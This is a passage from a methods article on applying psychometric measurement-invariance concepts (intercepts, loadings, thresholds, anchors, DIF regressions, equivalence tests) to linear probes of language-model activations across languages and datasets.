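Under the factor model, the expected projection is w·τ + (w·λ)η. If w·λ is equal in both languages, the only further requirement is that w·τ is equal too. Individual projections may still vary more in one language, because only strict invariance restricts the residuals.

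A probe can fail this condition and still rank texts well within each language. Suppose the English class means are 0 and 2, as before, but neutral Spanish texts have a mean projection of 1.5 and Spanish texts about wrong acts have a mean of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every class. The class means differ by 2 in both languages, so the AUROC is 0.998 in both. But the English threshold of 1 lies below the mean of the neutral Spanish texts, so the probe flags 84% of them. Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.95 in English and 0.16 in Spanish. A Spanish threshold of 2.5 would raise the Spanish value to 0.95.

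Thresholds also shift in real probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained correctness probes on textbook prose and tested them on the same held-out facts in four registers. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold with the highest J was a predicted probability of 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. Each register contained one correct and one wrong version of every fact, so different base rates can't explain the shifts, though each threshold comes from only 200 texts. Changing the threshold recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On clinical notes, accuracy was 0.595 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 0.650 at the best one, compared with 0.740 and 0.765 on textbook prose. The AUROC also fell, from 0.808 on textbook prose to 0.681 on clinical notes, so the probe's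 scores separated the classes less well in addition to shifting.

### Intercept, bias and threshold

The intercept of the activation, the bias of the probe and the decision threshold are easy to confuse. The intercept τ is a property of the language model. It is the expected activation of a neutral text in a given language, and w·τ is the expected projection of such a text. Training fits the bias b to a set of labelled texts. The user chooses the threshold, which is −b by default, but a user who minds missed cases more than false alarms will lower it.

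If the weights are scaled so that the English classes project to 0 and 2, the earlier formula for the best bias becomes

b = −w·τ − 1 + ⅛ log [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of wrong-act texts in the training set. The factor ⅛ is the residual variance, 0.25, divided by the gap of 2. The formula allows each of the three quantities to change while another stays the same:

| Training texts | w·τ | Bias b | Best threshold |
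|---|---|---|---|
| English, half about wrong acts | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| English, 20% about wrong acts | 0 | −1.17 | 1.17 |
| English, half about wrong acts, a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm | 0 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Spanish, half about wrong acts | 1.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spanish with a smaller shift, 80% about wrong acts | 0.17 | −1 | 1 |

The last Spanish probe has the same bias as the first English one, even though the intercepts differ, because the higher base rate cancels the shift. Comparing the biases of two trained probes therefore doesn't test scalar invariance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses "offset" for b, but here an offset is a difference in w·τ between groups.

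"Threshold" also has another meaning in psychometrics. For an item with categories, such as yes or no, it is the latent value at which the expected answer changes from one category to the next, and scalar invariance requires it to be equal across groups. A probe's verdict is an item of this kind. With a cut-off of t on the projection, the verdict changes at

η = (t − w·τ) / (w·λ)

The English cut-off of 1 on the projection corresponds to a different threshold on wrongness in each language. In English the threshold is 0.5, halfway between neutral and wrong. In Spanish it is −0.25, so even a neutral text is typically above it.

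### The limits of unlabelled text

A researcher who has only unlabelled posts cannot tell whether the intercept has shifted. Suppose the English posts have a mean projection of 0.4 and the Spanish posts a mean of 1.9. The difference of 1.5 could be an intercept shift or, at a loading of 2, a real difference of 0.75 units of wrongness. If texts were either neutral or wrong, a real difference would mean that 20% of the English posts and 95% of the Spanish posts are about wrong acts.

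With two such distinct classes, the researcher could use a histogram to tell the two explanations apart. An intercept shift would put the Spanish peaks at 1.5 and 3.5, while a real difference would leave them at 0 and 2 and change their heights. But wrongness usually comes in degrees, and if it varies smoothly, with the same spread in both languages, both explanations predict the same distribution of projections.

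Having many indicators doesn't solve the problem. If every intercept rises by c times its loading, the expected indicators become

τ + cλ + λη = τ + λ(η + c)

which is what they would be if every text in the group had c more units of wrongness. Factor analysts fix the latent mean at zero in one group and use the equal intercepts to estimate it in the other. Their test can detect intercept shifts that are out of proportion to the loadings, but it attributes a proportional shift to the latent variable. For 12 items on one factor, the test of equal intercepts therefore has 11 degrees of freedom, as the test of equal loadings does.

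To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs texts whose latent values are known to match, which is the purpose of anchor items.

### What translated anchors assume

A translated text is a good anchor only if translation preserves the latent value, which depends on what the probe measures. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict, before a model starts its answer, whether it will solve a maths problem. They translated 3,000 problems into nine languages. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the test problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. These translations can't serve as anchors for a success probe because the model's chance of success changes with the language, even though the content is the same.

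The study also shows that a shift is hard to interpret without anchors. When Paganelli and colleagues applied the English probe to the other nine languages, its mean AUROC was 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, was 0.125 instead of 0.031. Shifted intercepts may have contributed to this error, but even a fully invariant probe would overestimate the success rate in a language where success is rarer than in English, because its bias contains the English base rate.

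If η is the moral wrongness of the act a text describes, translating the text preserves η. If η also includes how speakers of the language would judge the act, even a perfect translation of a post about disobeying a parent may have a different η. The researcher has to choose between these definitions before choosing anchors, because under the second, part of the apparent bias is a real difference in η.

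Translation can also change the description of the act. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 morally labelled social media posts from English into Polish. One neutral English phrase about sleeping with someone became coarser in Polish. If coarse wording raises the projection, anchors like this one would make the Polish intercept seem too high. Claude Sonnet also judged about 200 posts from each of ten collections and found no problem in 94.6% of them, but a model may overlook faults in its own style of translation.

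Skórski found that classifiers usually had an AUROC only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in Polish than in English. This is good evidence that the Polish texts still contain the moral distinctions. But AUROC can't detect offsets, because it stays the same when every Polish score rises by the same amount. The largest gaps were for authority, one of the five moral foundations in the study. Skórski attributes them to cultural differences rather than translation errors, but the labels all come from the English posts, and no Polish speakers labelled the translations.

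Human translations are safer than translations by language models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 decision models in 13 languages other than English. It found that confidence thresholds set in English failed in other languages, and that test sets translated by language models understated the problem. For moral anchors, bilingual raters should also score the severity of each version without seeing the other. The researcher should choose the anchors before looking at any projections, and include neutral texts and texts about wrong acts.

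Translating in both directions also helps. Suppose the true Spanish offset is δ and translation raises a projection by t, perhaps because translated prose is stiffer. The Spanish projection then exceeds the English one by δ + t in pairs that began in English, and by δ − t in pairs that began in Spanish. The average is δ if translation has the same effect in both directions.

### Measuring the offset

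With a set of anchors, the comparison takes five steps:

1. Project both versions of each anchor text with the same probe, trained on other texts.
2. Subtract the English projection from the Spanish one within each pair, which cancels the content they share.
3. Average the differences separately for neutral texts and for texts about wrong acts. If the two averages disagree, the loadings differ and no single offset exists.
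4. Divide by the standard deviation of the English projections within a class, so that the result does not depend on the length of w.
5. Calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the pair differences, treating texts on the same topic as one cluster.

For example, 100 independent pairs might have an average difference of 1.5. If the residuals of the two versions are uncorrelated, the differences have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, and the 95% interval runs from 1.36 to 1.64. Dividing by 0.5 gives an offset of 3.0 standard deviations, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.3. If the residuals correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of the differences falls to 0.5, and the interval before division narrows to 1.40 to 1.60.

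The measured offset includes everything that changes with the language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that translation changes a problem's wording and tokenization, and possibly how the model represents the mathematics. If the goal is to use one threshold in two languages, it doesn't matter which of these changes moved the projection.

Establishing scalar invariance requires an equivalence test, as with the rotation of a direction. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. The researcher can base the test's margin on the errors that the user will tolerate. At a threshold of 1, an offset of 0.1 raises the false positive rate from 2.3% to 3.6%, and an offset of 0.25 raises it to 6.7%. To fit a 95% interval inside a margin of ±0.1, the researcher needs at least 193 pairs with unrelated residuals, even if the observed difference is zero.

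Averaging the full activation differences over the same pairs, instead of the projected ones, estimates the offset of the whole activation, τ_Spanish − τ_English. The dot product of this vector with w is the average offset along the probe. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) calculates similar vectors from parallel questions and answers and adds them to a model's activations. Adding one vector per language helped the models use English examples for tasks in other languages, in every combination of model and dataset. A constant shift therefore captures a useful part of the difference between languages, although even a long vector can have no component along w.

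### Partial invariance

In questionnaires, some items often keep the same intercepts across groups while others shift. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén argued in 1989 that researchers can still compare groups under this partial invariance, because the items with unchanged intercepts put the groups on a common scale.

For activations, the items are coordinates. Suppose two coordinates both have a loading of 2 and independent residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the intercept of the second is 1.5 higher in Spanish, while that of the first is the same in both languages. A probe that averages the two coordinates has an offset of 0.75 in Spanish. A probe that uses only the first has no offset, so its scores are comparable across the languages, but it is less precise because its classes lie 4 standard deviations apart instead of 5.7.

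A change of language probably shifts most coordinates, so a researcher can't just drop the affected ones, but the same method works with directions. The researcher estimates the shift τ_Spanish − τ_English from anchors and chooses weights that are orthogonal to it but still respond to wrongness. Such weights exist unless the shift lies exactly along λ, in which case unlabelled data could not distinguish it from a real difference in wrongness.

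Anchor texts can also give different offsets. Suppose that 30 of 40 translated pairs have the same projection in both languages, and the other ten, all about blasphemy, project 2 higher in Spanish. The average offset is 0.5, which matches none of the pairs. The intercepts could be equal and the blasphemy pairs unusual, but the projections would look the same if the Spanish intercept were 2 higher and the other 30 texts had each lost enough wrongness in translation to cancel the difference.

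Severity ratings from bilingual raters can help to decide. If the raters find the Spanish blasphemy texts more severe than the English ones, the latent values differ and the texts are bad anchors. If they find the two sets equally severe, the probe has an offset for that topic, and the researcher can compare the languages only on other topics or correct the projections topic by topic.

### Subtracting each language's mean

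Researchers often try to remove the offset without anchors by subtracting each language's mean activation from its activations. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Pires and colleagues found that subtracting the average difference between two languages made it easier to match translated sentences in multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, found that centring each language this way raised the average accuracy of matching sentences across 30 language pairs from 0.776 to 0.838. A linear map fitted to translated sentences raised it to 0.983. Such a map can also correct directions that have rotated or changed in scale, so the languages probably differ by more than a constant shift.

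Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared the activations of 88 languages in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words. For each language, they found a subspace that contained most of the variance. Projecting one language's activations onto another's subspace made the model's predictions much worse. In the middle layers, most of this effect disappeared when they first moved the subspace to the original language's mean. After centring, the typical difference between two languages in layers six to eleven was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees, or to a rescaling of each axis by a factor of less than 1.6. These results make the intercept the most likely cause when a probe fails in a new language. They aren't direct evidence about loadings, though, because Chang and colleagues compared overall variance, and a concept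 like wrongness may account for very little of it.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found similar results for individual words, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and the translation model NLLB-200. It divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. Centring each language raised this ratio from 1.15 to 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts.

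The weakness of centring is that the mean also contains the average amount of the concept. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) justifies the method by arguing that features common throughout a language, such as its function words, dominate the mean, while the meanings of individual sentences average out. But meanings average out only to their own average. If κ is the mean of η in a language, the projection after centring is

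w·(h − mean) = (w·λ)(η − κ) + w·ε

A term that depends on κ has replaced the intercept. Every language now has a mean projection of zero, so we cannot compare average wrongness across languages.

Centring can damage a probe that was already invariant. If 20% of the English posts and 45% of the Spanish posts are about wrong acts, and the class means are 0 and 2 in both languages, the overall means are 0.4 and 0.9. After centring, the English threshold moves from 1 to 0.6, and the mean for Spanish posts about wrong acts moves from 2 to 1.1. This gives the Spanish scores an offset of −0.5 relative to the English ones, so the probe detects 84% of the Spanish posts about wrong acts instead of 98%.

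The 101 concepts avoid this problem because they are the same in every language, so the languages' means can't differ in content. A researcher can do the same with a probe by calculating each language's mean activation from the anchors alone and subtracting it from the activations of that language's other texts. This removes the offset and preserves real differences between the posts.

Such a correction may not carry over to other kinds of text. Punglia and colleagues estimated the differences between the mean activations of eleven languages on competition maths problems. They removed the directions of these differences from activations on school maths problems, then trained new linear classifiers, which still identified the language correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Ten directions are enough to contain every difference between eleven means, and logistic regression can't tell classes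 apart if they all have the same mean. The language means on the school problems must therefore have differed in other directions too. If offsets depend this much on the type of maths problem, the anchors for forum posts should also be forum posts.

Researchers can also centre activations without intending to. Many standardise each coordinate before training, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they recalculate these figures for the Spanish texts, they centre Spanish separately and hide any offset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* transfers probes between models and applies the original model's standardisation unchanged. A test of scalar invariance must likewise apply the English means and standard deviations to both languages.

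### Comparing single texts

If scalar invariance holds, a difference in mean projection between two groups reflects a difference in mean wrongness. But an English and a Spanish text with the same projection may still differ in wrongness. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) examines this problem for questionnaires. Scalar invariance means that people with the same latent value have the same expected score. A psychologist assessing individuals knows their scores and needs the reverse, that people with the same score have the same expected latent value. Sočan calls this person comparison invariance.

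The two conditions differ because scores contain error. Let C be a score converted to latent units, which for a probe is (w·h − w·τ) / (w·λ). Let κ be the latent mean of the group and ω the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the latent variable. The best linear estimate of the latent value is then

E[η | score] = (1 − ω)κ + ωC

The latent value estimated from an unreliable score is thus pulled towards the group's mean. With a reliability of 0.5 in both groups and latent means of 0 and 1, a score of C = 1 implies an expected latent value of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. Under scalar invariance, the estimates agree at every score only if the groups have equal latent means and equal reliabilities. Strict invariance doesn't guarantee this agreement either, because it allows the means to differ.

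Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire that satisfied scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group's latent mean was 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its scores had a reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the less educated group. On a scale from 0 to 40, people from the two groups with the same score differed in expected resilience by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or below. This difference can therefore be small when the scores are fairly reliable and the groups are similar.

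It can be larger for probes, because collections of texts may differ far more in their average content. With the invariant wrongness probe, an English post with a projection of exactly 1 had a 20% chance of being about a wrong act, while a Spanish post with the same projection had a 45% chance. At a threshold of 1, the error rates for neutral and wrong texts are the same in both languages, but 91% of the flagged English posts and 97% of the flagged Spanish posts are about wrong acts. A moderator can therefore use one threshold to treat equally wrong texts alike in both languages, but also needs each language's base rate to judge how likely a particular flagged post is to be about a wrong act.

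A more reliable projection reduces the discrepancy. To get one, the researcher could paraphrase each text several times and average the projections. If the paraphrases preserve the wrongness and their residuals are unrelated, averaging four of them raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. In the example with latent means of 0 and 1, the expected latent values at a score of 1 then become 0.8 and 1. In practice the gain would be smaller, because paraphrases share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their errors are partly shared.

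## What cross-group transfer and joint model tests show

Researchers often train a probe in one group and test it in another instead of comparing loadings and intercepts. If a wrongness probe trained on English texts also works on Spanish texts, the model's activations for the two languages must have something in common. How much similarity researchers can infer depends on how they score the transfer, because each score ignores some differences between the groups.

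### What each transfer score can detect

Pair accuracy requires matched pairs, such as a story about a theft and the same story about a purchase. It is the share of pairs in which the text about the wrong act has the higher projection, so raising both projections equally doesn't change it. AUROC compares every wrong-act text with every neutral text, so it falls if some pairs project higher than others. Adding the same number to all projections, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. Accuracy and Youden's J need a threshold. If the researcher keeps the English threshold, a failure of configural, metric or scalar invariance can change them.

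The table applies these scores to the English probe with class means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 1. Residuals within a pair are independent except in the last row, where they share a common offset.

| Spanish projections | Pair accuracy | AUROC | J at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Halved gap: means 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
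| Halved gap and halved standard deviation | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Shifted means: 1.5 and 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.16 |
| Half of the pairs project 3 higher | 0.998 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

None of the scores detects the halved gap when the noise halves too. J is sensitive to the other failures but doesn't distinguish between them. For example, shifting both Spanish means up by 0.76 would give the same J of 0.68 as halving the gap with the noise unchanged.

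*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post on Llama-2-13b-chat, tested about 1,500 truth probes on 18 datasets. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The post mostly scored probes by comparing statements within a question, and otherwise chose the best threshold for each test dataset. Neither method can detect an offset between datasets, so the result is evidence that the probes rank statements similarly, but it doesn't test whether the datasets share a common threshold.

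A probe transferred to a new dataset can still rank examples well even when its predicted probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small probes, many of them linear, to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answer was correct. For one model, a probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on competition mathematics. But the transferred probe had an expected calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the other probe. An intercept shift could explain the higher error, and so could a lower share of correct answers on the harder problems.

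AUROC also understates losses near its maximum. The halved gap reduces it from 0.998 to 0.92, so the probe keeps 85% of its advantage over chance, although the separation between the classes has fallen by half. A remedy is to convert AUROC into that separation, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

This gives 4 for English and 2 for Spanish. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied this conversion to probes they transferred from one language model to another. The probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC but only 65–79% of its d′.

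### Transfer with partly overlapping directions

A probe can transfer almost perfectly even if its direction differs greatly from the best direction in the new group. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) show why in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let s be the separation, in standard deviations, that a probe trained on English texts achieves on Spanish texts, and z the separation that the best Spanish probe achieves. If the projections are normally distributed, the English probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), and the cosine between the two probes, weighted by the within-class covariance, is s/z. The AUROC can therefore be close to 1 when s is large, even if z is so much larger that the cosine is small.

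In all their language model data, z was above 20. At z = 20, a cosine of only 0.2 gives s = 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The estimates of z are probably too high because they come from the same texts used to train the probes, but the argument holds for any concept that is very easy to decode.

Their preferred measure is the covariance-weighted cosine described earlier, which uses the total covariance and so includes the difference between the classes. In the same example it is 0.90 instead of 0.2, because both probes' projections rise with the label and therefore correlate. For the same reason, it is a good predictor of transfer but a poor test of metric invariance. Across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, it explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC under every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

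Even untrained networks can produce features that transfer. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two known latent variables. A linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network with about 100 or more units. In a wide random network, the latent variables explained only about 20% of the variance in the features, compared with 99% in a network trained with strong weight decay. On out-of-distribution inputs, the random network did worse than the trained one at small widths but nearly as well at large widths.

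Poor transfer is equally ambiguous. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on five kinds of truth transferred well to each other but almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on single domains fails to find it.

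A successful joint probe shows that one direction can predict labels in every group, but the groups need not share a loading vector. Suppose the English loadings are (1, 0) and the Spanish loadings are (0, 1). The weights w = (1, 1) then give w·λ = 1 in both languages, although the loadings are orthogonal. More generally, if the loading vectors of several groups are linearly independent, some w gives the same nonzero w·λ in all of them. A space of thousands of dimensions can hold many linearly independent vectors, and the probe will classify well if there is little noise along w. Its success therefore can't show that the model represents the concept in the same way in each group.

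### A forward and a backward regression

Two regressions can show more than a transfer score. Both use the English probe's projections of labelled texts in both languages. The forward regression predicts the projection p from the label y, the group g (0 for English, 1 for Spanish) and their product:

p = β₀ + β₁y + β₂g + β₃gy + error

The product term β₃ is the difference between the two languages' gaps, so it tests whether the loadings are equal along the probe. The group term β₂ is the difference between the languages at y = 0, so it tests whether the intercepts are equal.

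The backward regression predicts the label from the English probe's log-odds. With equal base rates these are ℓ = 8(p − 1), where 8 is the English gap of 2 divided by the variance of 0.25. The researcher fits a logistic regression to the Spanish texts only:

log [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] = a + cℓ

If the English probabilities are also correct for Spanish, a is 0 and c is 1. In the halved-gap case, the correct Spanish log-odds are 4(p − 1), which is 0.5ℓ. In the shifted case, they are 8(p − 2.5), which is ℓ − 12.

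| | Halved gap | Shifted means |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: product term β₃ | −1 | 0 |
| Forward: group term β₂, labels coded 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Forward: group term β₂, labels coded −½ and ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Backward: slope c | 0.5 | 1 |
| Backward: intercept a | 0 | −12 |

An intercept of −12 is a very large error. For a Spanish text with a projection of 1, the English probe gives a 50% probability that the text is about a wrong act, when the correct probability is about 1 in 160,000.

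In the halved-gap case, the forward group term is 0.5 or 0, depending on how the researcher codes the labels. When the loadings are unequal, the difference between the languages depends on the zero point, as in the earlier comparison of intercepts. The product term is −1 under both codings, so the researcher should check it before interpreting the group term.

Psychometricians use a regression like the forward one to test single items for differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if people with the same latent value respond to it differently depending on their group. The review *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* gives the example of checking whether a translated question behaves like the original. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* sets out the usual equation,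 which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from ability (usually the total test score), group and their product. The item has uniform DIF if only the group coefficient differs from zero, and non-uniform DIF if the product coefficient does. *State of the psychometric methods* describes uniform DIF as a difference in the item's difficulty, which corresponds to the intercept, and non-uniform DIF as a difference in its discrimination, which corresponds to the loading.

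The researcher can test each term by comparing nested models. *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* starts with ability alone, then adds the group, then the product of the two. Each step adds one parameter, so the drop in −2 log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the new term's true coefficient is zero. The same test works for the forward regression if the texts are independent.

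The forward regression is the counterpart of the DIF equation. In a DIF test, ability is the predictor and the item response is the outcome. The label corresponds to ability, and the probe's reading corresponds to the item response. The backward regression looks more like the DIF equation because both are logistic, but it reverses the predictor and outcome.

It is also better to analyse projections than the probe's yes-or-no classifications. In the shifted case, the probe flags 84% of the neutral Spanish texts and nearly all of those about wrong acts. A logistic regression on these classifications would give a product term of about 5.9, wrongly suggesting unequal loadings, because the normal and logistic curves differ in their tails. A probit regression, which uses the normal curve, would give a product term of zero. But few samples would contain even one unflagged wrong-act text, so neither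 estimate would be reliable.

The backward regression has other limitations:

- Its intercept includes the base rate. If only 20% of the Spanish texts are about wrong acts, a fully invariant probe has an intercept of −1.39, so the researcher should balance the classes or subtract this amount.
- Its slope depends on the noise as well as the loadings. If the gap and the variance both halve, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, although each unit of wrongness moves the projection only half as far. If the loadings and intercepts are equal but the Spanish standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the slope is 0.25.
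- An overfitted probe gives log-odds that are too extreme even in English, so the slope should first be close to 1 on held-out English texts.

### Nested probes

Both regressions hold the English weights fixed. A researcher can instead fit probes to both languages together and add constraints one at a time, as in multi-group factor analysis. The table gives the number of parameters for two languages and activations with 4,096 coordinates.

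| Model | Log-odds in language g | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights and biases | w_g·h + b_g | 8,194 |
| Shared direction, free scale | s_g w·h + b_g | 4,099 |
| Shared weights, free bias | w·h + b_g | 4,098 |
| Everything shared | w·h + b | 4,097 |

The scale s_g must be positive, and fixing it at 1 in English leaves the Spanish scale free. If the Spanish loadings have rotated while the noise is the same, only the separate model fits. The halved-gap case needs a free scale, and the shifted case needs only a free bias.

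The chi-square test isn't suitable here because the models have thousands of weights and need a penalty to keep them small. A better comparison uses the models' losses on held-out texts. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, detects differences that accuracy misses. In the halved-gap case, the English probe classifies 84% of Spanish texts correctly with or without rescaling. Its log loss is 0.43 per text without rescaling and 0.36 with it, because the unscaled probe is too confident. In the shifted case, the English probe has a log loss of 2.2 on Spanish texts, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each label a probability of 0.5. Correcting the bias reduces the loss to 0.06.

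A shared probe may predict better than separate probes just because it learns from both languages' texts, while each separate probe learns from only one language's. With 100 texts per language, sharing can reduce the error in the weights by more than it worsens the fit, even if the loadings differ. The researcher can repeat the comparison with increasing numbers of texts and check whether the separate probes come to predict as well as the shared one. The researcher can also write each language's weights as a common vector plus a difference, and penalise only the difference strongly.

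When researchers split the data into training and test sets, they need to keep all versions of a text in the same set. Otherwise, the shared probe could be tested on the Spanish translation of an English text it was trained on. Confidence intervals also need to come from resampling whole items, each with all its translations and paraphrases. For example, if 100 items have four versions each and the losses of any two versions of the same item correlate at 0.5, the 400 texts provide only as much information about the average loss as 160 independent texts. Sadeghi and Becker follow this rule by resampling each question together with all its answers.

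Comparing nested probes resembles the psychometric tests for configural, metric and scalar invariance, but it tests whether prediction is invariant, because probe weights depend on the residual covariance as well as the loadings. In the earlier example with equal loadings and correlated Spanish noise, separate probes predict better than a shared one even though metric invariance holds. When the Spanish loadings were (1, 0.8), both languages had the same best probe, so a fully shared model predicts as well as separate ones even though metric invariance fails. Unequal base rates also make the fully shared model predict worse than a less constrained one when measurement is invariant. Millsap analysed this kind of conflict between invariant measurement and invariant prediction in psychological tests.

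Testing measurement invariance requires models that predict the activation from the label. The researcher fits h = τ_g + λ_g y, with λ and τ either separate for each group or shared across groups, and compares prediction errors on held-out texts. Kutluozen and colleagues use regressions in this direction to calculate how much of a vision model's feature variance is linear in known latent variables. For a single concept, this share is tiny. If the activation has 4,096 coordinates of unit variance and the class means are a distance of 5 apart, the label explains about 0.15% of the total variance at equal base rates. The researcher should therefore weight the errors by the inverse of a common residual covariance, or use matched pairs so that the shared content cancels.

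### Non-significant differences and equivalence margins

*Criterion M2*, part of the Mechanistic Validity framework for claims about the internals of language models, requires a test of invariance across prompt templates. The researcher compares a metric's mean across groups of templates with a Welch ANOVA, which does not assume equal variances. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

This rule favors probes tested on small samples. Suppose one template raises every projection by 0.5, which increases the false positive rate from 2.3% to 16%. With ten neutral texts per template, the test fails to detect this shift about 44% of the time. With 20,000 texts per template, it would usually detect a shift of 0.02, which increases the false positive rate only to 2.5%. The probe with the 0.5 shift would therefore pass more often than the probe with the 0.02 shift, even though the latter is much closer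 to invariant.

The framework's test across models has a similar weakness, because it only requires a transfer F1 score (which combines precision and recall) substantially above chance. In the shifted case, the English probe has an F1 of 0.70 on Spanish texts, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip, even though it flags most neutral texts. From a score above chance, we can reject the hypothesis that the groups have nothing in common, but invariance is a much stronger claim. The framework is right to treat claims about new models as unsupported until someone has tested invariance.

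An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference lies within the margin. A small sample can't provide this evidence because its confidence interval is too wide to fit inside the margin. A test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval.

The margin depends on how the researcher will use the probe. If a moderator accepts error rates of up to 5% in each class at the English threshold, the mean probe score must be at most 0.18 for neutral Spanish texts and at least 1.82 for Spanish texts about wrong acts. Setting margins for these two means is better than setting them separately for the intercept and the loading, because errors in the intercept and loading can add up or cancel.

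Comparing average wrongness requires a smaller margin. A projection difference of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the share of posts about wrong acts. If labels are coded 0 and 1 and that share is q in both languages, the Spanish average is off by β₂ + β₃q. In the halved-gap case this error is 0.5 − q, which is zero only when half of the posts are about wrong acts. The error must stay within the margin at every plausible q.

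Equivalence tests need a lot of data. The earlier minimum of 193 translated pairs for a margin of ±0.1 assumes that the observed difference is exactly zero. If the true difference is zero, a researcher needs about 430 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 90% interval, or about 1,700 pairs if the margin is ±0.05.

The same approach works for nested probes. The researcher could accept shared weights if the whole interval for the increase in held-out log loss is below 0.01 per text. The halved gap would fail because it increases the loss by 0.07. Passing the test would establish equivalent predictions but not equal loadings.

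### Correctness probes that follow the model's own judgement

A probe can transfer well because it detects a variable other than the intended one, and that variable also transfers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so such a probe might detect the model's judgement of its answer instead of correctness.

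To separate correctness from the model's own judgement, Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors. The models then judged their own answers, and Lu kept only the confident judgements. The decisive cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A correctness probe should rank the correct answers higher.

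Lu subtracted the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct answers in one domain and applied the resulting vector to the other domain. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the vector usually ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order. Lu did not use the models' judgements to fit the vector.

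Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement from all four combinations of the two labels. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction scored 0.17 to 0.44. The two labels are opposites in these conflict examples, so a correctness score below 0.5 means that the correctness direction also tended to follow self-judgement.

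This is a configural problem, because the probe measures a different latent variable from the one it is named for. Neither regression can detect the problem when the label is the only predictor, but the forward regression can if it also includes the suspected variable. Lu regressed the transferred scores on correctness, self-judgement and their product, and the self-judgement coefficient was larger than the correctness coefficient in every transfer. The sample contains only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it can't show how often self-judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

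### Steering transfer

A researcher can also test a direction by steering the model with it and measuring how the output changes. Steering corresponds more closely to the loadings, λ, than reading does. To make the rest of the model process a text as more wrong, the researcher should move the activation along λ. The best probe direction differs from λ because it also has components that only cancel noise.

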